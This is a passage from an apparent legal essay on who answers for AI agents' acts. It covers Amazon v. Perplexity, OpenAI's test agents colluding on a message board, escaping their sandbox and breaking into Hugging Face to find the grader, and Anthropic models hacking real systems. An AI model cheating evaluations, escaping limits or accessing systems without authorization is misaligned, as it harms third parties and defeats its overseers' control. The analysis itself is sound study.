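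On the broad description, the tests would attribute the chatbot's words to the company in all three cases, including the promise that the Hangzhou court refused to treat as the provider's. The court could have reached the same result by accepting that the words were the provider's but holding that no reasonable user would take them as a serious offer to pay 100,000 yuan.

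## Whose act is it when a user directs the agent? Amazon v. Perplexity

The companies in the chatbot cases ran their chatbots on their own websites, apps or accounts. Perplexity, an AI startup, makes an agent that its customers send to other companies' websites, including Amazon's. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the agent out of its store and, when Perplexity refused, sued under two anti-hacking laws. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. Perplexity's position is less clear under the tests of sponsorship, control and benefit.

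### How Comet's assistant shops

Perplexity's Comet is a web browser, much like Chrome, with an optional AI agent called the Assistant. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a nonprofit that defends civil liberties online, supported Perplexity in the appeal, and the judges thought its description of the system was the clearest they had. According to the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), Comet has three parts, though it may look like a single agent. The browser and the Assistant run on the user's computer, while the AI systems that work out what to do run on Perplexity's servers.

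Suppose a user asks the Assistant to find a replacement water filter on Amazon:

1. The browser requests a page from Amazon's servers and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, along with the user's request.
3. Perplexity's servers send back an instruction, such as which link to open.
4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, which requests the next page from Amazon, and the cycle repeats.

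If the user has signed in to Amazon, only the browser handles the password, which never reaches Perplexity. Amazon's servers therefore exchange messages only with the user's computer. But the Assistant can't shop on its own. It relies on "direction from the user and instructions from Perplexity's servers," according to the opinion, as quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction*.

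### Amazon's claims and the March injunction

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the Amazon store. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity then declined to use a "user-agent string," a label that would have let Amazon recognize the Assistant and block it. Amazon tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter, then sued in November 2025.

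Amazon brought its federal claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 criminal statute that also allows private lawsuits. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization or beyond its authorization, obtained information by doing so, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Amazon brought its second claim under California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone else to access it.

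On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order for which the plaintiff must show, among other things, that it will probably win. She thought the question was close, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Her main reason was that Amazon had not authorized Perplexity's access, and its customers' permission was not enough. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that the order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's protected systems and told it to destroy the data obtained there. The order never took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that Chesney delayed the order for a week so that Perplexity could appeal, and the Ninth Circuit then suspended it while considering the case.

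### Who entered Amazon's computers

According to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, Perplexity compared the Assistant at the June hearing to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address at checkout. Amazon replied that Perplexity itself had described the Assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper. According to a news story on Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested that perhaps "the user is giving the key to Perplexity," and Perplexity then enters Amazon's computers.

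Judge Milan Smith's August 4 opinion for a three-judge panel relied on two words in the federal statute, "accesses" and "whoever," and did not choose among these analogies.

The panel took its definition of "accesses" from *Van Buren v. United States*, a 2021 Supreme Court case. To access a computer is to enter it or a part of it, such as a folder or database. Perplexity had not entered directly, because its servers never communicated with Amazon's. The panel then considered whether Perplexity had entered indirectly by using the Assistant as its tool, and decided that the user was the one who accessed Amazon, "with the help of the Assistant." Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but doing so did not alone amount to entering.

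The statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which the panel took to mean a person. The Assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes," so it could not be the "whoever." Like DeMott's view of software as an instrument, this leaves open whose tool the Assistant is. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the definition of "whoever" that the panel cited, which includes corporations, so Perplexity could qualify just as easily as the user. The panel chose the user, whom it treated as the Assistant's operator.

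The panel also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favor. The rule applied even though Amazon's suit was civil, because the statute means the same thing in civil and criminal cases. The panel thought that holding Perplexity liable would stretch the statute far beyond Congress's purpose of stopping people from breaking into computers. It also worried that under Amazon's theory, shoppers could be criminally liable for helping Perplexity gain access.

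That last concern is a little odd, since under the panel's answer only the shopper accesses Amazon. Shoppers are probably safe, because they sign in to their own accounts. *Van Buren* also makes it hard to turn a breach of a website's terms into a federal crime, according to *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. But the panel did not decide whether anyone's access was authorized.

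### *Power Ventures* and the California statute

Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power Ventures ran a service that let people see their social media accounts in one place. Its users had willingly shared their Facebook passwords, but Facebook sent the company a cease-and-desist letter, and Power Ventures carried on. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarizes the decision as holding that a platform may revoke a company's access even if users have consented to it, and that continuing after such a letter violates the federal statute. Amazon's case looks almost identical on these points, and Amazon called Comet "a textbook violation," according to Konnath's *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot* (2026).

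The panel gave two reasons for treating the cases differently. The earlier opinion was mostly about authorization and simply assumed that Power Ventures had accessed Facebook's computers. Power Ventures' own systems had also caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine. The panel then compared Comet with the browser extension in *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), which collected data Meta had already sent to users. The trial court in that case held that the extension did not access Meta's servers. The Ninth Circuit acknowledged that the Assistant does more than collect data passively. The Assistant's activity thus falls between the two precedents, but the route its messages take aligns it with *BrandTotal*.

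The California claim should have been easier for Amazon. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) notes that the state's definition of access includes "causing input to" a computer's functions. When Perplexity's server picks a link and the Assistant opens it, Perplexity's instruction seems to at least partly cause the input that reaches Amazon. The panel replied that the statute still concerns "the person accessing or causing the access," and that this person was the user.

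This is the least convincing part of the opinion. An event can have several causes, and the panel did not explain why it counted only the user as a cause. The question could come up again in California's claim against OpenAI under the same statute, because no customer asked for the attack in that case.

### What the ruling leaves open

The Ninth Circuit decided only that, on the evidence so far, Amazon was unlikely to win under these two statutes. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," the panel wrote, and it expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the Assistant does. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the panel also declined to say how much control over an agent would make its developer the one accessing a website. Cooley thinks the result could change for an agent with more autonomy, or for one whose developer's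 servers contact the website directly. An agent that runs entirely in its developer's data center and opens Amazon from there would clearly fit the second description.

According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Those terms bind customers more easily than Perplexity. IAPP notes that Amazon's rules on agents apply to users who "use, allow, enable, or cause the deployment of an Agent," not to outside companies. Contract claims can still be powerful against a company that has accepted the terms. Ropes & Gray gives the example of hiQ, which copied public data from LinkedIn. hiQ won a ruling on the federal hacking statute in 2022, but a trial court then found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

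On August 18 Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling had weakened website owners' power to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents" (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses To Ban Perplexity Shopping Agent*, 2026). The court refused on September 10, so the case returned to the trial court.

Amazon filed an amended complaint there on September 21. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on contract law rather than hacking law, and that it accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. A false statement about the servers could matter a great deal, because the court assumed in its ruling that they never contact Amazon's. Amazon had also just begun to block Meta's AI assistant, Muse. Shoppers who used Muse saw a message that an "unauthorized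 AI agent" violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed." Both moves fit the Ninth Circuit's view that it is the customer who visits the store.

### Control over the errand and control over the steps

The ruling can also illustrate a control test, although the judges were interpreting an anti-hacking statute. They looked at who set the task and how the messages traveled. Perplexity wrote the software, chose each step on the website and stood to gain from people using Comet, but none of this made the access Perplexity's.

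Under the test in *CCNV v. Reid*, by contrast, control over the manner and means of the work matters more than control over the result. Someone who asks Comet for a water filter is in CCNV's position, because the shopper specifies the result while Perplexity's servers determine which links to open and in what order. Under this test, Perplexity has the better claim to being in control. Amazon similarly argued to the court that Perplexity's servers were not passive and that the Assistant's acts were therefore Perplexity's.

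In Perplexity's defense, a driver who follows a navigation app is still the one driving, not the app's maker, even though the app picks every turn. The user of Comet likewise chooses the errand, can call it off, and owns both the computer and the Amazon account. The comparison is weaker once the errand is under way, because a driver sees each turn and can ignore bad directions, whereas the Assistant carries out Perplexity's instructions itself and may do so while the user is doing something else.

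EFF mainly argued that providing a tool for visiting a website should not by itself make the developer liable under a law against computer break-ins. It warned that a broad reading would discourage useful tools and let dominant websites shut out competitors. It also stressed that most of Amazon's pages are public. That point would be a good answer to a complaint about browsing products, but Amazon's claims concerned password-protected customer accounts. Responding to the ruling, EFF wrote that web companies too often use the hacking statute to bully "upstarts and innovators." The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* similarly calls the decision a win for "user control," and for journalists and researchers who study platforms.

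These are good reasons to keep a criminal statute narrow, but much weaker reasons to attribute an agent's act to the user when deciding who should pay for an accident. The same is true of the panel's focus on the route the messages took. Someone who guides a friend around a shop by telephone has not entered the shop, but may well share the blame if the directions send the friend into a shelf of glasses. The panel left room for such liability by not ruling on torts.

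An attribution rule based on routing would also be easy to avoid. Miller (2026), in *Amazon loss in US Perplexity AI case could rewrite rules*, reports that the decision could give developers a strong incentive to run their agents through users' browsers and devices. Wilson Sonsini already advises developers to avoid direct connections between their systems and other companies' websites. If two shopping agents made the same mistake, the rule would treat it as the developer's act only when the agent ran in a data center rather than on the customer's laptop.

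In comments that follow McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, compares the Ninth Circuit's ruling with *Cablevision*, a copyright case with a similar answer. It concerned a service that recorded television programs on the company's equipment, and the court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. So copyright sometimes treats what a company's machine does as the customer's act, even though it can also make a company the author of what its staff create. Anyone who wants to apply the authorship rule to AI agents needs to explain why the *Cablevision* rule shouldn't apply to them.

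One reason is that a person who records a television program has chosen everything that will be in the copy, while a person who gives an agent an errand has chosen very little of what it will do. *Cablevision* therefore fits best when the user's instruction is detailed and the agent follows it closely.

Goldman also recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers grab scarce seats. As he understands the facts, the brokers ran the software themselves, but RMG kept helping, for instance by relaying their requests through many internet addresses so that Ticketmaster could not easily block them. He suggests that courts may start to examine how much a provider does for its users, and treat the provider as the one acting once its help passes a threshold that no court has yet defined.

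### The three tests for the user and for Perplexity

The user passes the sponsorship test easily. A shopper who sends the Assistant to buy a filter starts the errand, and the order goes through in the shopper's account and name. Perplexity passes if the activity is helping people shop on Amazon, since it built and launched the service for tasks like this one, but it did not initiate the particular order. Amazon does not see Perplexity's name, but only because Perplexity chose not to identify the Assistant. That choice should not help Perplexity, or companies could deliberately fail the test by disguising their agents. Perplexity's customers know whose agent it is. When Amazon complained that the Assistant might choose worse products, the judges answered that shoppers would blame the Assistant, because they had decided to use it.

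The user and Perplexity also both pass the control test. The user can choose the task and stop it, while Perplexity picks the steps and can change how the Assistant behaves for everyone. Perplexity could presumably also keep the Assistant off Amazon altogether, as Chesney's order would have required.

The user benefits by getting the filter, and Perplexity benefits because people have a reason to use a browser in which it has invested millions of dollars. Perplexity gains less than the user from any single order, but it also passes the benefit test if we count the benefit from the service as a whole, as seemed best for the chatbots.

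The three tests therefore don't determine whether the act is the user's or the company's. There is no need to pick one, because the law often holds two parties liable for the same act, as it does with a careless driver and the driver's employer.

It would make sense to divide responsibility between the user and the company according to what went wrong. If a shopper tells the Assistant to pay with a stolen card, the fraud is mainly the shopper's. If Perplexity's servers misread a screenshot and the Assistant orders twelve filters instead of one, the shopper requested the purchase, but Perplexity chose the step that caused the loss. Attributing the order only to the shopper would make the shopper pay for a mistake that Perplexity could much more easily have prevented.

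Amazon's grievance hardly depends on attributing the Assistant's conduct to Perplexity, because Perplexity itself decided to leave the Assistant unlabeled and to ignore Amazon's letter. But Amazon sued under statutes that require access, and the panel thought that only the shoppers had gained access.

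## Agents that escape their operator's limits: OpenAI and the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company whose platform people use to share AI models and data. No person had asked them to, whereas Perplexity's customers wanted its agent to visit Amazon. OpenAI had built the models and set the agents to work for its own purposes, so there was no customer or other company to share the blame. The hard question is whether an organization must answer for agents that escaped its limits. Two lawsuits in California approach this differently. In one, a nonprofit argues that the break-in was OpenAI's own act, or at least that OpenAI caused it. In the other, the state complains mostly about what people at OpenAI did and said beforehand, so it has much less to prove about attribution.

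### The test and the break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must find a software weakness and use it to retrieve a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company runs such tests to learn what its models can do and what safeguards they need before release. To measure the models' full abilities, it left out safeguards used in its public products, including classifiers that stop a model from pursuing risky hacking. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part.

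OpenAI wanted the agents to work separately and without the internet. Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that 700 of these joined the attack. The agents got out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's production systems. According to METR (2026), the attack began on July 11 and wound down after many of the agents' runs ended the next day.

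According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials for its production systems. They downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data, and copied some private data into public datasets. They also got into an application and an account belonging to customers of two other services.

METR and Redwood Research concluded in August that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer," the program that graded the agents' solutions (quoted in SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*). A month earlier, Fortune (2026) had reported that the agents seemed to be looking for the answers to the test. Of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among the 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved. Most of the agents had already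 gotten the right answer by cheating, but some had read online that the scorer would also check how they had found it, so they kept looking for a way to fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, and the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

### What people at OpenAI knew

In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using a message board and some forbidden internet access. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside the company's network, and staff traced it to agents in the ExploitGym test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. A week later, the agents' activity crashed an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on July 7. By the next day, the agents had built a new message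 board.

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19 OpenAI's monitoring raised another alarm because agents were attacking OpenAI's internal systems. The investigation led staff to the Hugging Face break-in on July 20, and OpenAI publicly admitted its involvement on July 21.

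An OpenAI team had seen the message board in late May, but the company says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand its significance. Nobody outside OpenAI has published a full check of this account. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to study how the models behaved, but only from July 7 to 13 according to Fortune (2026), or from June 26 to July 13 according to SC Media UK. Both periods exclude the late-May sighting and OpenAI's response on July 19, which would matter most to a court trying to establish what employees knew.

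### LASST's claim that OpenAI broke in

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on September 29, 2026. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that this appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems. LASST's central claim is that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents."

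LASST relies on the California computer-access statute that Amazon used against Perplexity. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI knowingly and without permission accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused someone else to access them. LASST also cites section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, which bars defendants from arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously.

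"Accessed" and "caused" lead to different arguments. If the agents' access was OpenAI's own, a court must both attribute the break-in to OpenAI and find that OpenAI acted knowingly. The investors had the same problem with the false letters, but here there is much better evidence of what went on inside the software. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST alleges the agents themselves "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face. OpenAI has published some of the agents' written reasoning. One agent noted that it was attacking a third party, that this was potentially outside the intended scope, and that it was "arguably unauthorized."

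A court following *Operational Agency* could use such a record, but it would still need a reason to treat the agents' knowledge as OpenAI's. American agency law usually attributes what an employee knows to the employer, except when the employee acts against the employer and solely for someone else's purposes. OpenAI could invoke that exception by analogy, since the agents also attacked its own network and never warned anyone. LASST could reply that the agents were still trying to pass OpenAI's test.

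The alternative is that people at OpenAI caused the access. Lotz reports that LASST alleges employees or officers did so "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness." Willful blindness roughly means deliberately avoiding confirmation of something one thinks is probably true. This version attributes only human decisions to OpenAI, such as disabling safeguards and assigning tasks the agents couldn't solve as intended. That attribution is legally uncontroversial, though knowledge is harder to prove. The late-May team knew that agents had reached the internet, but nothing public suggests that anyone foresaw a break-in at Hugging Face. Restarting the tests in July looks careless, but carelessness doesn't amount to willful blindness. LASST might have to combine what separate teams knew, and courts disagree about whether a company can "know" something this way.

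In the Perplexity case, the Ninth Circuit read the same statute to cover only the shopper. That reading does not bind California's courts, and the Hugging Face attack involved no shopper.

LASST also accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices for making unsafe decisions and leaving other people to bear the harm. That accusation is about OpenAI's own policy, so it would survive even if a court attributed the break-in to the agents alone.

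The suit could fail before a court reaches any of this, because LASST sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires a private plaintiff to show its own injury. LASST alleges that its staff diverted dozens of hours to briefing officials and the public about the attack. Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, told WIRED that Hugging Face was "the obvious potential plaintiff" but was not taking action. Hugging Face has instead asked OpenAI for a public record of everything the agents did and for $100 million worth of computing power, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*.

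The attack could also lead to a copyright claim, since the agents copied private code and republished some private data. Ritti (2026), in *OpenAI agent breach strains IP rules built around human conduct*, notes that the attack raises the question of whether developers are liable under intellectual property law for what their agents do. Under *Thaler*, the agents did not legally author anything they wrote on the message board. But someone may still be liable for the copies they made, as the platform was in the Ultraman case.

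### California's claim about OpenAI's own choices

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's operating company on November 16, 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute. A public nuisance is, roughly, an unreasonable interference with something the whole community is entitled to, such as clean water or a passable road. The state argues that OpenAI's tests endanger anyone with a computer connected to the internet.

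In its complaint, the state calls the break-in "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" and dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. Its main allegations, however, are about what people did, and depend little on whether the agents' acts are attributed to OpenAI. It alleges that people at OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models they knew to be dangerous, ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped, and assured the public that such tests were strictly controlled.

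The allegation about public statements depends least on attributing the agents' conduct to OpenAI. If OpenAI told its customers that it monitored its tests constantly and it did not, the statement was misleading when OpenAI made it, whether or not an agent ever escaped. The allegation about unsafe testing involves the agents, but only as a danger that OpenAI created. Similarly, a factory that stores explosives carelessly beside a school can be a nuisance before anything explodes. The host state in the International Law Commission's embassy example is also responsible only for its own failure to protect the embassy.

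In exchange, California has to prove more about OpenAI's conduct, including that the danger was foreseeable and the precautions inadequate. LASST could in principle win on its broadest theory without showing that anyone at OpenAI made a bad decision. Most of the evidence is in OpenAI's files, and the state alleges that OpenAI has answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

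Some of that evidence is already in dispute. The state says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, however, the company's own alarm alerted it on July 19, and it then contacted Hugging Face. If OpenAI is right, its monitoring worked, but about a week too late. The state also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. How strongly this shows that the attack was foreseeable depends on how many of those incidents OpenAI knew about before July.

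### Remedies and OpenAI's answers

California wants civil penalties, an injunction and "abatement," an order to remove the danger. LASST wants an injunction and its attorneys' fees. Neither plaintiff is seeking money for Hugging Face, so a judge in either case could rule for the plaintiff without deciding who should bear Hugging Face's losses.

LASST's proposed injunction would attribute agents' conduct to OpenAI by forbidding the company from knowingly accessing computers without authorization, whether directly or "through artificial intelligence agents that they develop, deploy, modify, or use." The word "develop" covers far more than what happened in July. It could include an agent that a bank builds on an OpenAI model and runs itself, though the knowledge requirement would presumably protect OpenAI in most such cases.

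OpenAI calls LASST's suit "completely without merit" while accepting that the incident was serious. A fuller defense would probably draw on the technical report, which describes the agents' actions as unintended and attributes their escape to previously undiscovered flaws in another company's software. But OpenAI has conceded that the incident "should never have occurred" and that, in hindsight, some early signals should have led to a quicker response. These concessions help California more than LASST because they are about precautions. As of early December 2026, there were no reports of a ruling in either case, and California's suit was less than three weeks old.

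### An evaluation that served OpenAI and an attack that did not

OpenAI passes the sponsorship test if the activity in question was the evaluation, because it chose the tasks, ran them on its own systems and paid for the computing. Hugging Face didn't see OpenAI's name during the attack. That matters less than it would for a chatbot, whose customers rely on the name above the chat window, because the victim of a break-in doesn't rely on anything the intruder says.

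If the activity was attacking Hugging Face, OpenAI did not initiate it. But OpenAI had asked the agents to break into computer systems, and only the target was wrong, so the broad description is more plausible here than it would be if an agent had left a spreadsheet task to hack a hospital. The attack was also closer to the purpose of the assignment than the earlier example of a system that writes to investors and starts trading shares.

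The benefit test is harder. OpenAI wanted to learn how capable its models were, and it benefits from that knowledge when it prepares a product for release, but the attack did not provide it. Even if the agents had fooled the scorer, OpenAI would not have benefited, because a company that wants an accurate measurement is worse off with a falsely high score than with a low one. The agents also damaged OpenAI's network, and OpenAI had to pause the training of its newest models.

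OpenAI meets the test if it counts the benefit from the activity as a whole, as with the chatbots. A company that gains from testing dangerous models should expect some losses from tests that go wrong.

### The employee who breaks the rules to finish the job

Suppose a lock manufacturer employs someone to pick its locks in a closed workshop. When she gets stuck on a difficult lock, she breaks into the firm next door because she thinks it keeps notes on how her boss will grade the exercise. She knows her employer has forbidden her to leave the workshop.

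An employee can break a rule and still be acting within the scope of employment. In *Limpus v. London General Omnibus Company*, an English case from 1862, a driver pulled across the road to block a rival's bus. His employer had given its drivers printed instructions not to race or obstruct other buses, but it was still liable because he was doing his job, even though he did it badly. Otherwise, any employer could avoid liability by telling its staff not to harm anyone.

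The lock picker has gone further from her job than the driver. He was driving a bus on its route and trying to win passengers for the company, whereas she has left the premises and wants to deceive her boss. To argue that she is still serving some purpose of her employer and is not on a frolic, she could say that she was trying to complete the exercise it gave her. Her employer could reply that it wanted to know whether its locks were safe, and that a faked result defeats this purpose.

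California's courts generally put less weight on the employee's motive and more on whether the risk is typical of the employer's business. That approach favors attributing the agents' conduct to OpenAI. A company that trains agents to break into software, and then removes the restraints its customers' agents have, can expect one of them to eventually break into software it wasn't meant to attack.

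OpenAI also had more influence over its agents' motives than an employer has over a lock picker's. It trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. It later found that a training run that contributed to the model had reinforced complex forms of cheating, which became more common during the run. The closest human equivalent may be a sales team whose bonus scheme rewards fraud. The managers never ordered the fraud, but they would have trouble claiming that the sales staff acted purely on their own.

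The analogy is weaker for some of the 700 agents, which OpenAI reports stopped pursuing their own tasks and began gathering access and credentials for the group. One wrote that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. Of the conduct in this case, this comes closest to a frolic. Other agents saw what was happening on the message board and declined to take part.

Separating the agents that were still working on the test from those that had drifted away from it would be a poor basis for deciding Hugging Face's losses. The agents shared credentials and finished each other's work, so Hugging Face would have to show which agent took which file and what it was trying to achieve at the time. Copyright's organizational-author rules avoid this inquiry by treating the combined result as the organization's, as the Shenzhen court did with the work of Tencent's several teams.

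### Whether losing control ends attribution

OpenAI describes the attack as evidence that AI agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed." If attribution depends on control, an organization that has lost control of its agent would seem to have a good argument against attribution, because it did not choose the act, did not know about it, and had tried to prevent it.

But OpenAI kept the right to stop the agents even after it lost control of where they could go. It took their messaging channel offline on July 5, and it stopped the ExploitGym evaluations shortly after investigating the alarm of July 19. The on-call staff who let the test continue in June evidently thought they could stop it. The agents ran on OpenAI's computers throughout.

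OpenAI also had tools it did not use. When it later repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses with its public ChatGPT models, the research model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may slightly overstate what its July tools would have done, because OpenAI has improved its monitors since.

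OpenAI had a reason to leave out the classifiers, because the evaluation could not measure a model's hacking ability if the model refused to hack. That reason does not apply to monitoring, since a system that reads an agent's reasoning and alerts a human when the agent goes outside the evaluation would not lower a legitimate score. The control test would count against OpenAI even without this evidence, because that test depends on the right to control. The evidence matters more to California's claim that OpenAI took too few precautions.

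If losing control of an agent fully excused a company, the company would be responsible for the agent only if it stayed within its limits. Companies would then have less reason to build strong limits for the agents most likely to hurt strangers. Platformer, a technology newsletter, argues that AI companies can be responsible for their models' behavior without fully controlling it, and that the Hugging Face attack shows both the responsibility and the lack of full control.

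Attribution has to end at some point. If thieves stole a model and ran it on their own computers, OpenAI could no longer direct or stop it, and what the thieves did with it would not be OpenAI's act. An agent that copied itself to machines beyond its developer's reach, which OpenAI's agents had not done, would be a harder case, since nobody else would control it either. The law on dangerous animals may be a better guide there. A zoo is usually liable for injuries its escaped tiger causes, even if the zoo took every precaution. A court can reach that result without treating the tiger's act as the zoo's own.

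### Anthropic's agents and the targets they took for simulations

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed four similar incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

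These break-ins are easier to attribute to Anthropic than the Hugging Face attack is to OpenAI. OpenAI's agents left their assigned target, and some acknowledged in writing that they had, whereas Anthropic's models were attacking what they had reason to think was the target. In the lock manufacturer's case, it is as if the employer had told its lock picker that she was going to an empty practice house, but had given her the wrong address. She would be doing the job she had been given, so her employer could hardly call the break-in a frolic.

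Proving that Anthropic "knowingly" accessed someone's computer would be harder, because neither its staff nor, for the most part, its models seem to have believed the targets were real. Still, Anthropic judged the models' behavior misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment. A plaintiff who only had to prove carelessness could ignore the models' reasoning and point to the human error in configuration.

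The word "rogue" can describe both an agent that defies its operator and one that follows a mistaken briefing. If the agent defied its operator, the operator can argue against attribution, but the agent may have left a record of knowing that it was doing wrong. The operator has almost no such argument if the agent was following a mistaken briefing, though the evidence of knowledge is also much weaker.

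Anthropic has also warned investors that it could be liable for what its agents do. Companies routinely disclose legal risks that they would contest in court, so the warning is not an admission of liability. But having given it, Anthropic would find it awkward to tell the next victim that nobody could have expected such a claim.

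## Several organizations behind one system: Mobley v. Workday and the PocketOS deletion

OpenAI and Anthropic both built and ran the agents that broke into other companies' computers, but most businesses buy their AI from someone else. When software rejects a job applicant, the employer can blame the software company, and the software company can say that hiring is the employer's business. A federal court in California is considering this problem in *Mobley v. Workday*. The problem also came up in April 2026, when a coding agent deleted the data of PocketOS, a small software business. Four companies, including PocketOS itself, had a part in the deletion.

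### Mobley's hundred rejections

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's hiring software and been rejected every time. One job was much like the work he was already doing as a contractor for Hewlett Packard. He applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but none of the employers.

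Mobley sued under federal laws against discrimination based on race, age and disability. He claimed that Workday had discriminated on purpose and that its software had a "disparate impact," meaning it screened out protected groups disproportionately, regardless of intent. The main laws cover employers and employment agencies, and Workday said it was neither.

In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let most of the case proceed in July 2024. The laws define "employer" to include "any agent of" an employer. Lin held that a company can be such an agent if an employer delegates to it "functions traditionally exercised by an employer," such as rejecting candidates. Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers did this, partly because a rejection sent in the middle of the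 night suggested that no human recruiter had made the decision. The parties had already agreed on roughly this test, according to questions that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2024) sent them in May. Workday did not challenge agent liability itself until the hearing. Lin thought this was too late but explained why she would have rejected the argument anyway.

Her test leaves out most software vendors. If an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and discards everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet has no part in deciding whom to hire. The company whose e-mail service delivers the rejections is not an agent either. Workday's tools allegedly go beyond applying an employer's criteria by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

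Lin also asked Workday about a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers don't know this, so they have not discriminated intentionally. If discrimination law doesn't cover the vendor, nobody is liable for intentional discrimination, even though the vendor intended it. She did not want companies to escape liability by saying they had handed the decision to "someone else (or here, artificial intelligence)."

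However, Lin dismissed Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination because Mobley had alleged no facts suggesting that Workday wanted its tools to discriminate. Even showing that Workday knew of the effect would not have been enough. The investors who received false letters had similar trouble proving what the company in their case knew. A disparate impact claim does not depend on anyone's state of mind, so it is unusually well suited to harm done by software.

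### The agent is the company

The "agent" in Lin's ruling is Workday, Inc., not its software. Her statement that the law does not distinguish "between delegating functions to an automated agent versus a live human one" could suggest otherwise, but she held that the company could be liable. The ruling is therefore consistent with the American Law Institute's requirement that a legal agent be a person.

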